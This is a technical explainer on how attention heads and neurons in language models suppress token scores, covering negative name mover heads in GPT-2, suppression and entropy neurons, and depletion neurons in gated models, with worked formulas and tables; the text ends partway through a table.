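# Neurons and attention heads that suppress tokens in language models

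## How a component of a language model raises or lowers a token's score

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by giving a score to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Thousands of small components, which here means attention heads and neurons, add to each score or subtract from it, and researchers call the subtracting effect suppression. They began to study it after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two components of a small model that reliably lowered the score of the correct answer to an easy question. Much of the later work asks whether this is the defect it appears to be.

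### From scores to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens: the words, word fragments and punctuation marks of a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and on which researchers made many of the early findings, has a vocabulary of about 50,000. At each point in a text the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

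P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), so the probabilities do not change. "This component lowers the logit of X" therefore always means that it lowers X's logit relative to those of other tokens. Lowering one token's logit by 1.5 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising all the others by 1.5.

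*Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, uses the example "All's fair in love and". The proverb ends in "war", but a model may well rank "love" highest because texts often repeat their own words. In an illustration with invented numbers, the logits are 3.0 for "love", 2.5 for "war" and 1.0 for a single entry representing everything else. The exponentials are 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. If a component lowers the logit for "love" by 1.5, its exponential falls to 4.5, and the probabilities become 23%, 63% and 14%.

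"War" is now the top prediction, although its logit did not change. Softmax redistributes the probability that "love" lost among the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had, so "war" remains about 4.5 times as likely as all tokens besides these two combined. Suppression therefore helps most when the correct token is already the second most likely.

### What one neuron or one head contributes

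Each token position has its own vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position and then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in this model. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) of neurons, which works on one position at a time. Every head and neuron adds an output vector to the position's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasized in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs so far, and that the heads within a layer act independently. Because components cannot overwrite the stream, they can remove something from it only by adding its negative.

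At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits. It holds one vector u_y for each token y, and the logit of y is the dot product of u_y with the final stream. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component.

For a neuron the term is short. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe a neuron by an input vector w_in, which determines how strongly it responds to a given stream, and an output vector w_out, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. If a is the response, or activation, then

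effect on the logit of y = a × (u_y · w_out)

and a × W_U·w_out gives the effect on the whole vocabulary at once. An activation of 3 and a dot product of −0.5 would produce the drop of 1.5 in the example above. Training fixes w_out, so a neuron raises and lowers the same tokens in every text, and only the strength varies. (In GPT-2 the activation can dip slightly below zero, which reverses the effect, but weakly.) One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years.

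A head's term has one more ingredient. To add something at the last position, a head gives every position t up to that point an attention weight α_t. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector v_t from the stream at each position, and an output matrix W_O projects that vector back to the size of the stream. Altogether,

effect on the logit of y = Σ_t α_t × (u_y · W_O v_t)

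Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this decomposition on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to see whether a system prompt or a conflicting user request contributes more to the next token. Attention weights are never negative, so a head can lower a token's score only through a projected value vector whose dot product with the token's unembedding vector is negative. For example, if a head places 0.6 of its attention on "love" and this dot product is −2.5 for "love", the head lowers that word's score by 1.5.

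Unlike a neuron, an attention head has no fixed list of tokens whose scores it raises or lowers, because its value vectors depend on the text. If W_O and the matrix that produces the value vectors together map each token to roughly the negative of its own unembedding vector, the head can lower the score of almost any token in the vocabulary, as long as the token has already occurred and the head attends to it.

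Both formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard size just before the unembedding. The scale factor depends on everything in the stream, so the terms in the sum are not exactly independent. A common remedy is to hold the factor at the value it had in the actual run. Wang and colleagues left layer normalization out of some of their measurements on GPT-2 Small, after finding that attempts to approximate it were complicated and gave similar results.

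### How researchers measure the effect

Direct logit attribution applies these formulas to a real text by running the model, recording what one component added to the residual stream, and multiplying that by the unembedding. The result includes only the component's direct effect on the logits. If a head in layer 5 writes something that a head in layer 9 uses, the layer 5 head's result leaves out its effect through the layer 9 head.

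The logit lens applies the final steps to the entire stream at an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist. The formula in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, includes the final normalization. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still pairs the lens, which measures the running total, with direct logit attribution, which measures a single contribution to it. The lens can show, for example, whether "love" already has the highest score before a particular head acts. Readings from early layers are often nonsense because the stream there may not line up with the unembedding.

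Unlike those two tools, ablation changes the model. It removes a component's output and lets the rest of the network run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts, because later components may depend on that average as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation. The choice of reference texts affects what mean ablation removes. Theirs had the same sentence patterns as the test sentences but unrelated names, so a head's average output could still carry the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name.

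Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a single run on a different text. This shows how the difference between the two texts affects the model's output through that component. Path patching, a narrower version, replaces only what travels along a chosen route and holds the other heads at their original values. Researchers use it to separate a head's direct effect on the model's output from its effect through later heads.

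Researchers usually score all of these interventions by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Any constant added to all logits cancels out. However, the difference also stays the same when a component lowers both answers' logits equally, and a change in the difference does not show which of the two logits changed.

### The two heads in the indirect-object task

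Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's (odds of about 35 to 1), and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because a correct answer there has to beat every other token in the vocabulary and not just the other name.

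Wang and colleagues wanted to find the circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the task. To find the heads that act directly on the output, they path-patched each head in turn, with replacements from sentences about three random names. Patching three of the heads sharply reduced the logit difference. These "name mover" heads put most of their attention on the correct name (0.59 on average) and copy it to the output. Patching two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), increased the logit difference.

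These two heads attend to names, as name movers do, but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by passing the model's internal representation of a name through each head's weight matrices with the sign flipped. The same name came out among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers called the pair "negative name mover heads". McDougall and colleagues define the broader term "negative head" as any attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens.

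An appendix gives the size of the effect. Running the circuit alone, with every other head held at its mean, gives a logit difference of about 3.10. Removing L11H10 from the circuit gives 3.13, removing L10H7 gives 3.27, and removing both gives 4.07. Removing L11H10 therefore raises the difference by only 0.03 when L10H7 is present, but by 0.80 when L10H7 is absent. This suggests that L11H10 takes over some of L10H7's function when L10H7 is removed. Such compensation by later components for the removal of an earlier one is called self-repair.

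Wang and colleagues guessed that training leaves such heads in place because they help the model "hedge". Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty, and lowering confidence could reduce the penalty overall. The researchers did not test this idea, but they found that both heads also lower the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, so the behavior is not limited to names. McDougall and colleagues later found that L10H7, on ordinary text, mostly lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat.

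The same circuit contains another group, the "S-inhibition" heads (S for the subject of the sentence, John). They reduce the name movers' attention to "John", which keeps those heads from copying it. The name can be confusing because this suppresses attention and doesn't require a negative term in the logit of "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in the output of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with the two people's roles exchanged, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name on average.

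### A lower logit, a lower task score and lower confidence

Accounts of negative heads often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that a component lowers a token's logit. Direct logit attribution can establish this for a given text, but it doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills in a Sudoku-like grid, where certain heads each cover a block of rows or columns. When a digit already appears in a column, the head for that block lowers the digit's logit across the whole column. The puzzle's rules require this, so lowering the logit is part of doing the task.

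A separate claim is that a component lowers the model's score on a task, so that removing the component improves the score. Such a component can be called an "anti-task component", which leaves open what it does elsewhere. L10H7 and L11H10 qualify on the indirect-object task. But a component could also qualify without directly lowering the right answer, by raising the wrong answer or misdirecting the attention of a later head. Whether a component helps or hurts also depends on the text. In the "love and war" example, the drop of 1.5 cuts the training penalty from 1.05 to 0.46 if the next word is "war", but raises it from 0.55 to 1.46 if the next word is "love" again.

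Then there is the claim that a component lowers the model's confidence in general, by spreading probability more evenly over the vocabulary. The usual measure of that spread is entropy, which is higher the more even the distribution. The example shows how little this need have to do with lowering one token:

| | "love" | "war" | everything else | entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 57% | 35% | 8% | 0.88 |
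| "love" lowered by 1.5 | 23% | 63% | 14% | 0.91 |
| All logits halved | 47% | 36% | 17% | 1.03 |

Lowering the score of "love" changes which word scores highest but barely changes the entropy, and the top probability rises from 57% to 63%. Halving every logit flattens the distribution and keeps the words in the same order. Real models contain components that do something like this halving. Gurnee and colleagues describe a small set of neurons that work through the final layer normalization. Such a neuron adds length to the residual stream in directions the unembedding hardly uses, so the normalization shrinks everything else and all the logits move closer together, without any token being singled out. The hedging idea is about confidence, but the experiments on the indirect-object task compared the scores of two names, which cannot show whether L10H7 and L11H10 make the model's predictions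 less confident overall.

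## Neurons in the last layers that lower groups of related tokens

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so researchers can list its effect on every vocabulary token (W_U·w_out) without running the model on any text. Gurnee and colleagues computed these lists for five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each copy has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. That is too many lists to read, so the researchers looked at the shape of the distribution of values in each list to find neurons that lower a small group of tokens.

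### Classifying neurons by the shape of their effects

For a list of effects x with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

variance = mean of (x − μ)²

skew = mean of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

Variance measures how widely the effects spread. Skew is negative when the longer tail lies below the mean and positive when it lies above. Kurtosis is large when a few extreme values account for most of the spread. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

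Suppose a neuron lowers 1% of the vocabulary by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The mean effect is −0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the lowered tokens sit almost ten standard deviations below the mean. Cubing that distance and weighting it by 1% gives a skew of about −9.8. The fourth power gives a kurtosis of about 98. Other simple cases come out very differently:

| Effect on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
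|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens lowered by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | suppression |
| 1% of tokens raised by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | prediction |
| Half raised by 0.5, half lowered by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | partition |
| 1% lowered by 1, with random noise of 0.1 on every token | 0.02 | −3.5 | 27 | suppression |

Gurnee and colleagues define suppression neurons as those with high kurtosis and negative skew, and prediction neurons as those with high kurtosis and positive skew. A partition neuron has high variance, because it raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the other. When they compared skews in the last four layers, they kept only neurons with a kurtosis above 10. A neuron with effects as clean as those in the first row would exceed 10 only if it lowered less than about 8% of the vocabulary.

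The researchers first subtract the vocabulary average from the unembedding vectors. After this centering, lowering 1% of the tokens by 1 gives the same values as raising the other 99% by 1, namely −0.99 for the small group and +0.01 for the rest.

Skew and kurtosis measure how selective a neuron is, not how strong. Doubling w_out doubles the neuron's effect on every token but leaves both statistics unchanged. A neuron can therefore have the typical skew and kurtosis of a suppression neuron and still have little effect on the output, because its output vector is short or because it seldom fires. The two statistics also don't show whether the lowered tokens are related. A neuron that lowered 500 random tokens would have the same skew and kurtosis as one that lowered 500 number tokens.

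To check for a common property, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests. Each test labels tokens by some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's effects the label accounts for:

reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(unlabeled) + β × σ²(labeled)] / σ²(all)

Here β is the fraction of tokens that carry the label. If the labelled tokens are exactly the lowered 1% in the first row of the table, the effects do not vary within either group, so the reduction is 1. If half of the lowered tokens and no others carry the label, the reduction is about 0.5. However, the comparison of layers uses only the moments, so it may include neurons that lower unrelated tokens.

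Like direct logit attribution, the method ignores later layers. This matters little for a neuron in the last layer but more for one halfway through the model.

### What the neurons lower, and in which layers

Some of the groups are very clearly defined. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. The neuron that lowers whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 has a counterpart, a prediction neuron that raises them. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers, and one partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space (in GPT-2, mostly the starts of words) and lowers those that don't. Several neurons in the same model often affect the same class of tokens, with some raising them and others lowering them.

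In GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common with each layer from about the middle of the model, but at the very end there is an abrupt change and suppression neurons far outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, and Gurnee and colleagues also found it in five Pythia models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also finds both kinds in the last layers of OLMo-7B, which has a different type of neuron.

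Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model first producing candidate tokens and then sharpening or calibrating the distribution. But sharpening and calibrating can conflict, because calibrating a model that is too sure of its first choice means flattening the distribution. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, call the last stage "residual sharpening", yet their logit-lens measurements show entropy rising in the final layers of some Pythia models. The number of neurons doesn't establish whether these layers sharpen or calibrate the distribution, because many other components in them also change the entropy.

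Looped models run one block of layers several times and then finish with a section that runs once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same classification to several of these models and finds that prediction and suppression neurons tend to sit in the final section. Ouro is an exception, with such neurons inside the repeated block. In Ouro, the first layers of each new pass have to convert the residual stream back from something close to a token prediction before computation can continue. This fits the idea that these neurons belong to the step that turns the model's internal state into a choice of token, wherever that step happens.

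### When suppression neurons fire

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they lower. A neuron that lowers years, for instance, tends to fire when the text continues with a year such as "1970", although one might expect it to fire when a year would be wrong.

Such a neuron often lowers the score of the right answer, but whether this does harm depends on what the rest of the model has already predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year follows 60% of the time in a certain kind of context, but the other components together give years a probability of 80%. The average training penalty for predicting whether a year comes next is then 0.78. A neuron that lowers the scores of all year tokens by about 1 reduces the probability to 60% and the average penalty to 0.67. The penalty rises from 0.22 to 0.51 in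 the 60% of cases where a year does come next, but falls from 1.61 to 0.92 in the other 40%.

Years are rare, so the finding is also compatible with a neuron that fires mostly where no year follows. If years made up 0.5% of all tokens, and the neuron fired before 60% of years and before 1% of everything else, a year would follow only 23% of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the neurons fire when a member of the group is plausible but not certain. Under this interpretation, a suppression neuron responds to much the same evidence as a prediction neuron for the same group but pushes the group's logits in the opposite direction.

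### The ensemble hypothesis

Several neurons raise the scores of year tokens and several others lower them, even though one neuron with the right weight could apply the net effect. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neurons form an ensemble, in which each makes an imperfect estimate of whether a year comes next. Because the errors are partly independent, the sum would be more robust and better calibrated than any single estimate.

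The size of the benefit depends on the word "independent". If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten estimates with independent errors cuts the variance to a tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates still leaves 55% of the variance, and adding more hardly helps. So the hypothesis requires neurons that respond to the same thing but make errors on different texts.

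Gurnee and colleagues list several other explanations for near-duplicate neurons. Training penalizes large weights, which may favor spreading a job over many neurons. Some duplicates could be left over from earlier in training. Two neurons could also respond to the same common feature, such as "a year is likely", but differ on rarer features that nobody has looked at. The researchers compared neurons by their weights and found very few literal duplicates, which they count as evidence for ensembling and for the rarer-features explanation. But the comparison covered neurons in general, and it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

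Lad and colleagues ran a partial test on GPT-2 XL. They built a balanced set of texts in which the next token did or didn't end in "ing", and took the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read neuron activations, to tell the two cases apart. Every probe on a group of the best neurons beat every probe on a single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and some were about as accurate as the model. Groups of prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy.

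The result shows that the neurons carry different information about the same question, as an ensemble requires. It is weaker evidence that the model combines them well, because comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's favors the probe. Training chose the probe's weights for this one task, while the model has to use its fixed output vectors. The probe also had to answer only a yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose among all tokens. The best individual probes read suppression neurons, which supports the finding about when those neurons fire, since a neuron can only be a good sign of "ing" if its activity tracks "ing".

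A direct test would first check calibration. It would group contexts by the total probability the model gives to years and measure how often a year follows in each group. If the ensemble hypothesis is right, removing all the year-suppressing neurons together should make the model overconfident about years and raise its loss, while removing any one of them should make little difference. The test would also need to measure the correlation between the neurons' errors separately for texts where a year follows and texts where none does, because neurons that all detect years will correlate for that reason alone. If one neuron with a rescaled output vector could replace the group without making the model's predictions worse, the ensemble hypothesis would be wrong.

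### An amendment to the view that neurons promote concepts

In the leading account of feed-forward layers before this work, suppression played a minor role. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split each layer's output into the contributions of its neurons, as the formulas above do. They concluded that the layers form predictions mainly by promoting tokens, although any neuron could in principle promote some tokens and eliminate others.

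Part of the evidence came from human annotators, who read the 30 tokens that each output vector raises most and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. In GPT-2, they linked 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. This procedure cannot find a suppression neuron because it leaves out the tokens that a vector lowers most. If a neuron lowers the tokens for years and leaves other tokens nearly unchanged, its top 30 tokens are likely to look like noise.

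In the other part, Geva and colleagues measured promotion and elimination directly, using 2,000 text samples and a GPT-2 with the same dimensions as the models Gurnee and colleagues later examined. They took the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer and recorded their effect on one reference token. In "saturation" events, the token the model finally predicts rises to first place and stays there. In "elimination" events, the token currently ranked first falls sharply in rank.

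| GPT-2, ten largest contributions | Highest effect | Mean effect | Lowest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation (token rises to first place) | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Elimination (favorite loses its place) | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Even when the top token loses its place, the average effect on it is close to zero, which suggests that the layer as a whole promotes other tokens above it rather than pushing it down. But in a typical event of either kind, at least one of the ten neurons lowers the reference token by several logits, and averaging hides this.

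The design also left out much of what Gurnee and colleagues later found. The saturation events all came from before the last layer, while suppression neurons are most common at the very end of the model. Both measurements follow a single token, so they miss neurons that lower a group of runner-up tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues present their result as a refinement, that late feed-forward layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them. That description seems right. The earlier measurements still hold for the middle of the model, where prediction neurons are the more common kind. But they don't support the general claim that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, because the neurons were interpreted using only the tokens they raise.

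### Entropy neurons, which flatten the whole distribution

The classification by moments can miss what a neuron does when the variance is close to zero, because a neuron that affects all tokens almost equally appears to do nothing. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 945 of the last layer had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model but the 15th largest weights. Training penalizes large weights, so these presumably help the model in some way.

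This neuron is one of those that flatten the output distribution by increasing the norm of the residual stream before the final layer normalization. If its output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and raises the stream's variance fourfold, the normalization divides by twice as much and halves every logit. When the researchers increased the neuron's activation, the normalization scale and the entropy rose far more than with 20 random neurons, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier writes in almost the opposite direction (the cosine between their output vectors is −0.89) and lowers the entropy.

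Forcing a neuron to a set value shows what it can do, not what it does on ordinary text, and Gurnee and colleagues saw cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy. In 2024 Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined the normal behavior of such neurons. They found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, that have next to no influence on the logits, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. They also measured each neuron's effect on the loss twice, once normally and once with the normalization scale frozen:

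share of the effect due to rescaling = 1 − (effect with frozen scale / total effect)

The share was around 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% for those of Pythia and Gemma, which rely less on this mechanism. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale would miss most of what these neurons do in the first three models.

Stolfo and colleagues also found evidence for hedging, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a guess about their two attention heads. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents very large losses where it is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model strongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy", and the neuron reduced the loss. The researchers also fed the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens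 again. The model became very confident on the second pass, and when they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy fell by up to 70% more. This experiment measured confidence directly, unlike the work on the indirect-object task.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the mechanism further with GPT-2 models retrained to run without layer normalization. Entropy neurons should not work without it, and these models are indeed overconfident. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons from an ordinary GPT-2 Medium brought its entropy to the same level as the retrained version's, about 2.785, but the two models still differed by 0.06 in loss. Disabled entropy neurons are therefore not the only reason for the overconfidence.

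Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. They gave models a false statement ("Paris is the capital of Italy") followed by its opening words, and recorded whether the model repeated the false answer, gave the true one or gave neither. Removing 12 entropy neurons from Phi-1.5 changed the kind of answer more often than 99% of removals of 12 random neurons did, but the changes were small. Of the answers that had been neither, 2.5% became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were removed. Of the true answers, only 0.4% became copies, compared with 0.2%. The neurons therefore have some influence on copying, but in this model they rarely determine whether it gives a learned fact or repeats a false prompt. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B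 have smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights, the feature first used to find entropy neurons, do not identify them in every model.

### Token-frequency neurons, which follow how common a token is

Stolfo and colleagues described another kind of neuron, which changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. The natural logarithms of the frequencies differ by 9.2 between a token that makes up 1% of the text and one that makes up a millionth of it. A neuron that lowers logits by a tenth of the log frequency therefore lowers the common token's logit by 0.92 relative to the rare one's. Like a suppression neuron, it favors some tokens over others, but it affects the whole vocabulary to varying degrees rather than one group of related tokens.

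These neurons matter for confidence because a model with little information to predict from relies on overall word frequencies. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to the frequency distribution. Neuron 417 in the last layer moves predictions toward that distribution and makes them less confident by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. According to Stolfo and colleagues, this works because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

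Two later studies look for neurons that affect rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) uses saved checkpoints of Pythia models to follow how a small group of last-layer neurons with an unusually large influence on rare tokens forms during training. Some of these neurons promote rare tokens and others suppress them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) extends the search to GPT-2 and to several model sizes. Both studies identify neurons by mean ablation, measuring the change in loss on rare tokens. Their "suppressing" neurons therefore need not have the high kurtosis and negative skew that define a suppression neuron by its weights. *Distributed Specialization* leaves out the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently across analyses.

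## Neurons that subtract the token or feature they detect

Some neurons fire in response to a token or feature in the residual stream and then subtract it. To find them, researchers have to compare what a neuron reads with what it writes, because its output weights show which tokens it suppresses but not what makes it fire.

### Detectors of the current token

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron's output is either zero or positive. The researchers recorded whether each neuron's output was zero or positive on more than 5 million tokens of text.

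They looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five tokens. A detector had to fire at least 95% of the times one of its tokens occurred, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The words before the token therefore have almost no effect on whether the detector fires.

The 66B model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Voita and colleagues searched the lower half of each model, where neurons fire rarely. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer, while in smaller models the number rises over the early layers and then falls. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't, so the 66B model's detectors together cover over 10,000 tokens, although no single layer covers more than about 1,500. The 350M model's neurons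 are not comparably sparse, possibly because it applies layer normalization after each block instead of before it.

One detector in layer 10 of the 66B model fires on "school". It promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which could come next, and the tokens it suppresses most are all forms of "school". A "weather" detector in layer 5 promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Over 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, compared with the roughly 50% expected if inputs and outputs were unrelated.

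This evidence concerns the direction of the output vectors. Voita and colleagues did not remove the detectors, so it remains unclear how much of a token's identity the detectors erase or how much worse the model would predict without them.

### Why a model would remove the current token

The residual stream at "school" begins with the embedding of "school", and by the last layer it has to represent the next token instead. OPT uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. If e is the embedding of "school", the starting vector alone therefore contributes

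e · e = |e|²

to the logit of "school" (before normalization). That is more than it contributes to any other token with an embedding of the same length. If nothing offset this contribution, it would favor repeating the word immediately, which ordinary text seldom does. Early layers need the word's identity to work out what the text is about, but at the output it mostly gets in the way.

A token's identity could also fade without being subtracted. Suppose the residual stream has a component of length 1 along the direction for "school", and later components of the model add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. After normalization, "school" makes up about a tenth of the stream, though its contribution is still positive. If a neuron also subtracts 0.9 along the "school" direction, that share drops to about a hundredth.

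Voita and colleagues contrast this explicit removal with the earlier view that useful additions simply obscure the current token. Both make the token's identity harder to read from the residual stream, so they are hard to tell apart from the stream alone. A negative projection onto the triggering token distinguishes removal.

The "school" detector suppresses a word the model has just read, whereas the suppression neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium act on words the model may be about to predict.

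### Gated neurons and the relation between input and output

Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and many other newer models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors instead of one. If x is the normalized residual stream, then

x_gate = w_gate · x

x_in = w_in · x

activation = Swish(x_gate) × x_in

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)). The neuron adds the activation times w_out to the stream. Swish is close to ReLU for large inputs, but it dips to about −0.28 when z is near −1.3. Gemma replaces Swish with GELU, which has a similar shape according to *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017).

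The neuron's effect on what it reads follows from the formula. Writing a multiple of w_out changes the stream's component along w_in, and if one ignores normalization,

change along w_in = Swish(x_gate) × x_in × (w_in · w_out)

Suppose the gate is open, meaning that x_gate is positive. If w_in and w_out point in similar directions, the change has the same sign as x_in, so the neuron strengthens whatever it found. If they point in opposite directions, the change has the opposite sign and the neuron weakens it. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They sort neurons into six classes by the cosines between the output vector and the two input vectors, with 0.5 as the threshold:

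| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Effect with the gate open | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction that opens the gate | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens a direction when a separate condition holds | 122,347 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction that opens the gate | 847 |
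| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens a direction when a separate condition holds | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | raises or lowers the gate's direction, depending on x_in | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | writes to some other direction | 192,377 |

(The counts include "atypical" neurons, whose two input vectors are not at the angle one would expect for the class.)

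Suppose a conditional depletion neuron's w_gate detects that a verb is likely to come next and its w_in detects "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron reduces any evidence for or against "review".

The table gives only the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out) because its sign has no meaning by itself. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of this cosine without changing the neuron's behavior.

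A threshold of 0.5 is far above what chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length used in OLMo-7B, typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. A neuron with a cosine of −0.3 between w_in and w_out weakens what it detects, yet it may count as orthogonal output. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many in the orthogonal class have cosines somewhat above or below it.

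### Enrichment comes early and depletion late

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. The last layers have fewer neurons outside the orthogonal class, and many of those perform depletion or proportional change. Some models, especially the OLMo ones, also have a group of conditional depletion neurons in the layers after the middle. In OLMo-1B, these peak at 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

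Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons help remove features that aren't needed for the next prediction, which would fit the "residual sharpening" stage that Lad and colleagues proposed for the end of the model. They didn't test this by ablation. The negative median is also limited evidence, since a layer can have one even if few of its neurons reach −0.5.

The order appears to be the reverse of what researchers saw in older models without gates. Voita and colleagues found their detectors early in OPT, and in GPT-2 the neurons with opposed input and output vectors are also mostly in earlier layers. But the OPT result is compatible with early enrichment. The 5,351 detectors make up about 0.2% of the 66B model's neurons, too few to shift a layer's median. Voita and colleagues also selected them by when they fire and didn't measure the angle between their input and output weights.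 A gated model could have similar detectors among its many early enrichment neurons.

### Six neurons in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze then examined one neuron from each class in the last four layers of OLMo-7B. They used the kurtosis of the neurons' output effects to choose ones that act on a clear group of tokens. They then searched 20 million tokens of training text for the strongest activations in each direction. In the table, "28.4737" means neuron 4737 of layer 28.

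| Neuron | Class | Word | Strongest positive activation | Strongest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | enrichment | "review" | 13.75 (raises it) | −2.25 (lowers it) |
| 28.9766 | conditional enrichment | "well" | 18.63 (raises it) | −3.66 (lowers it) |
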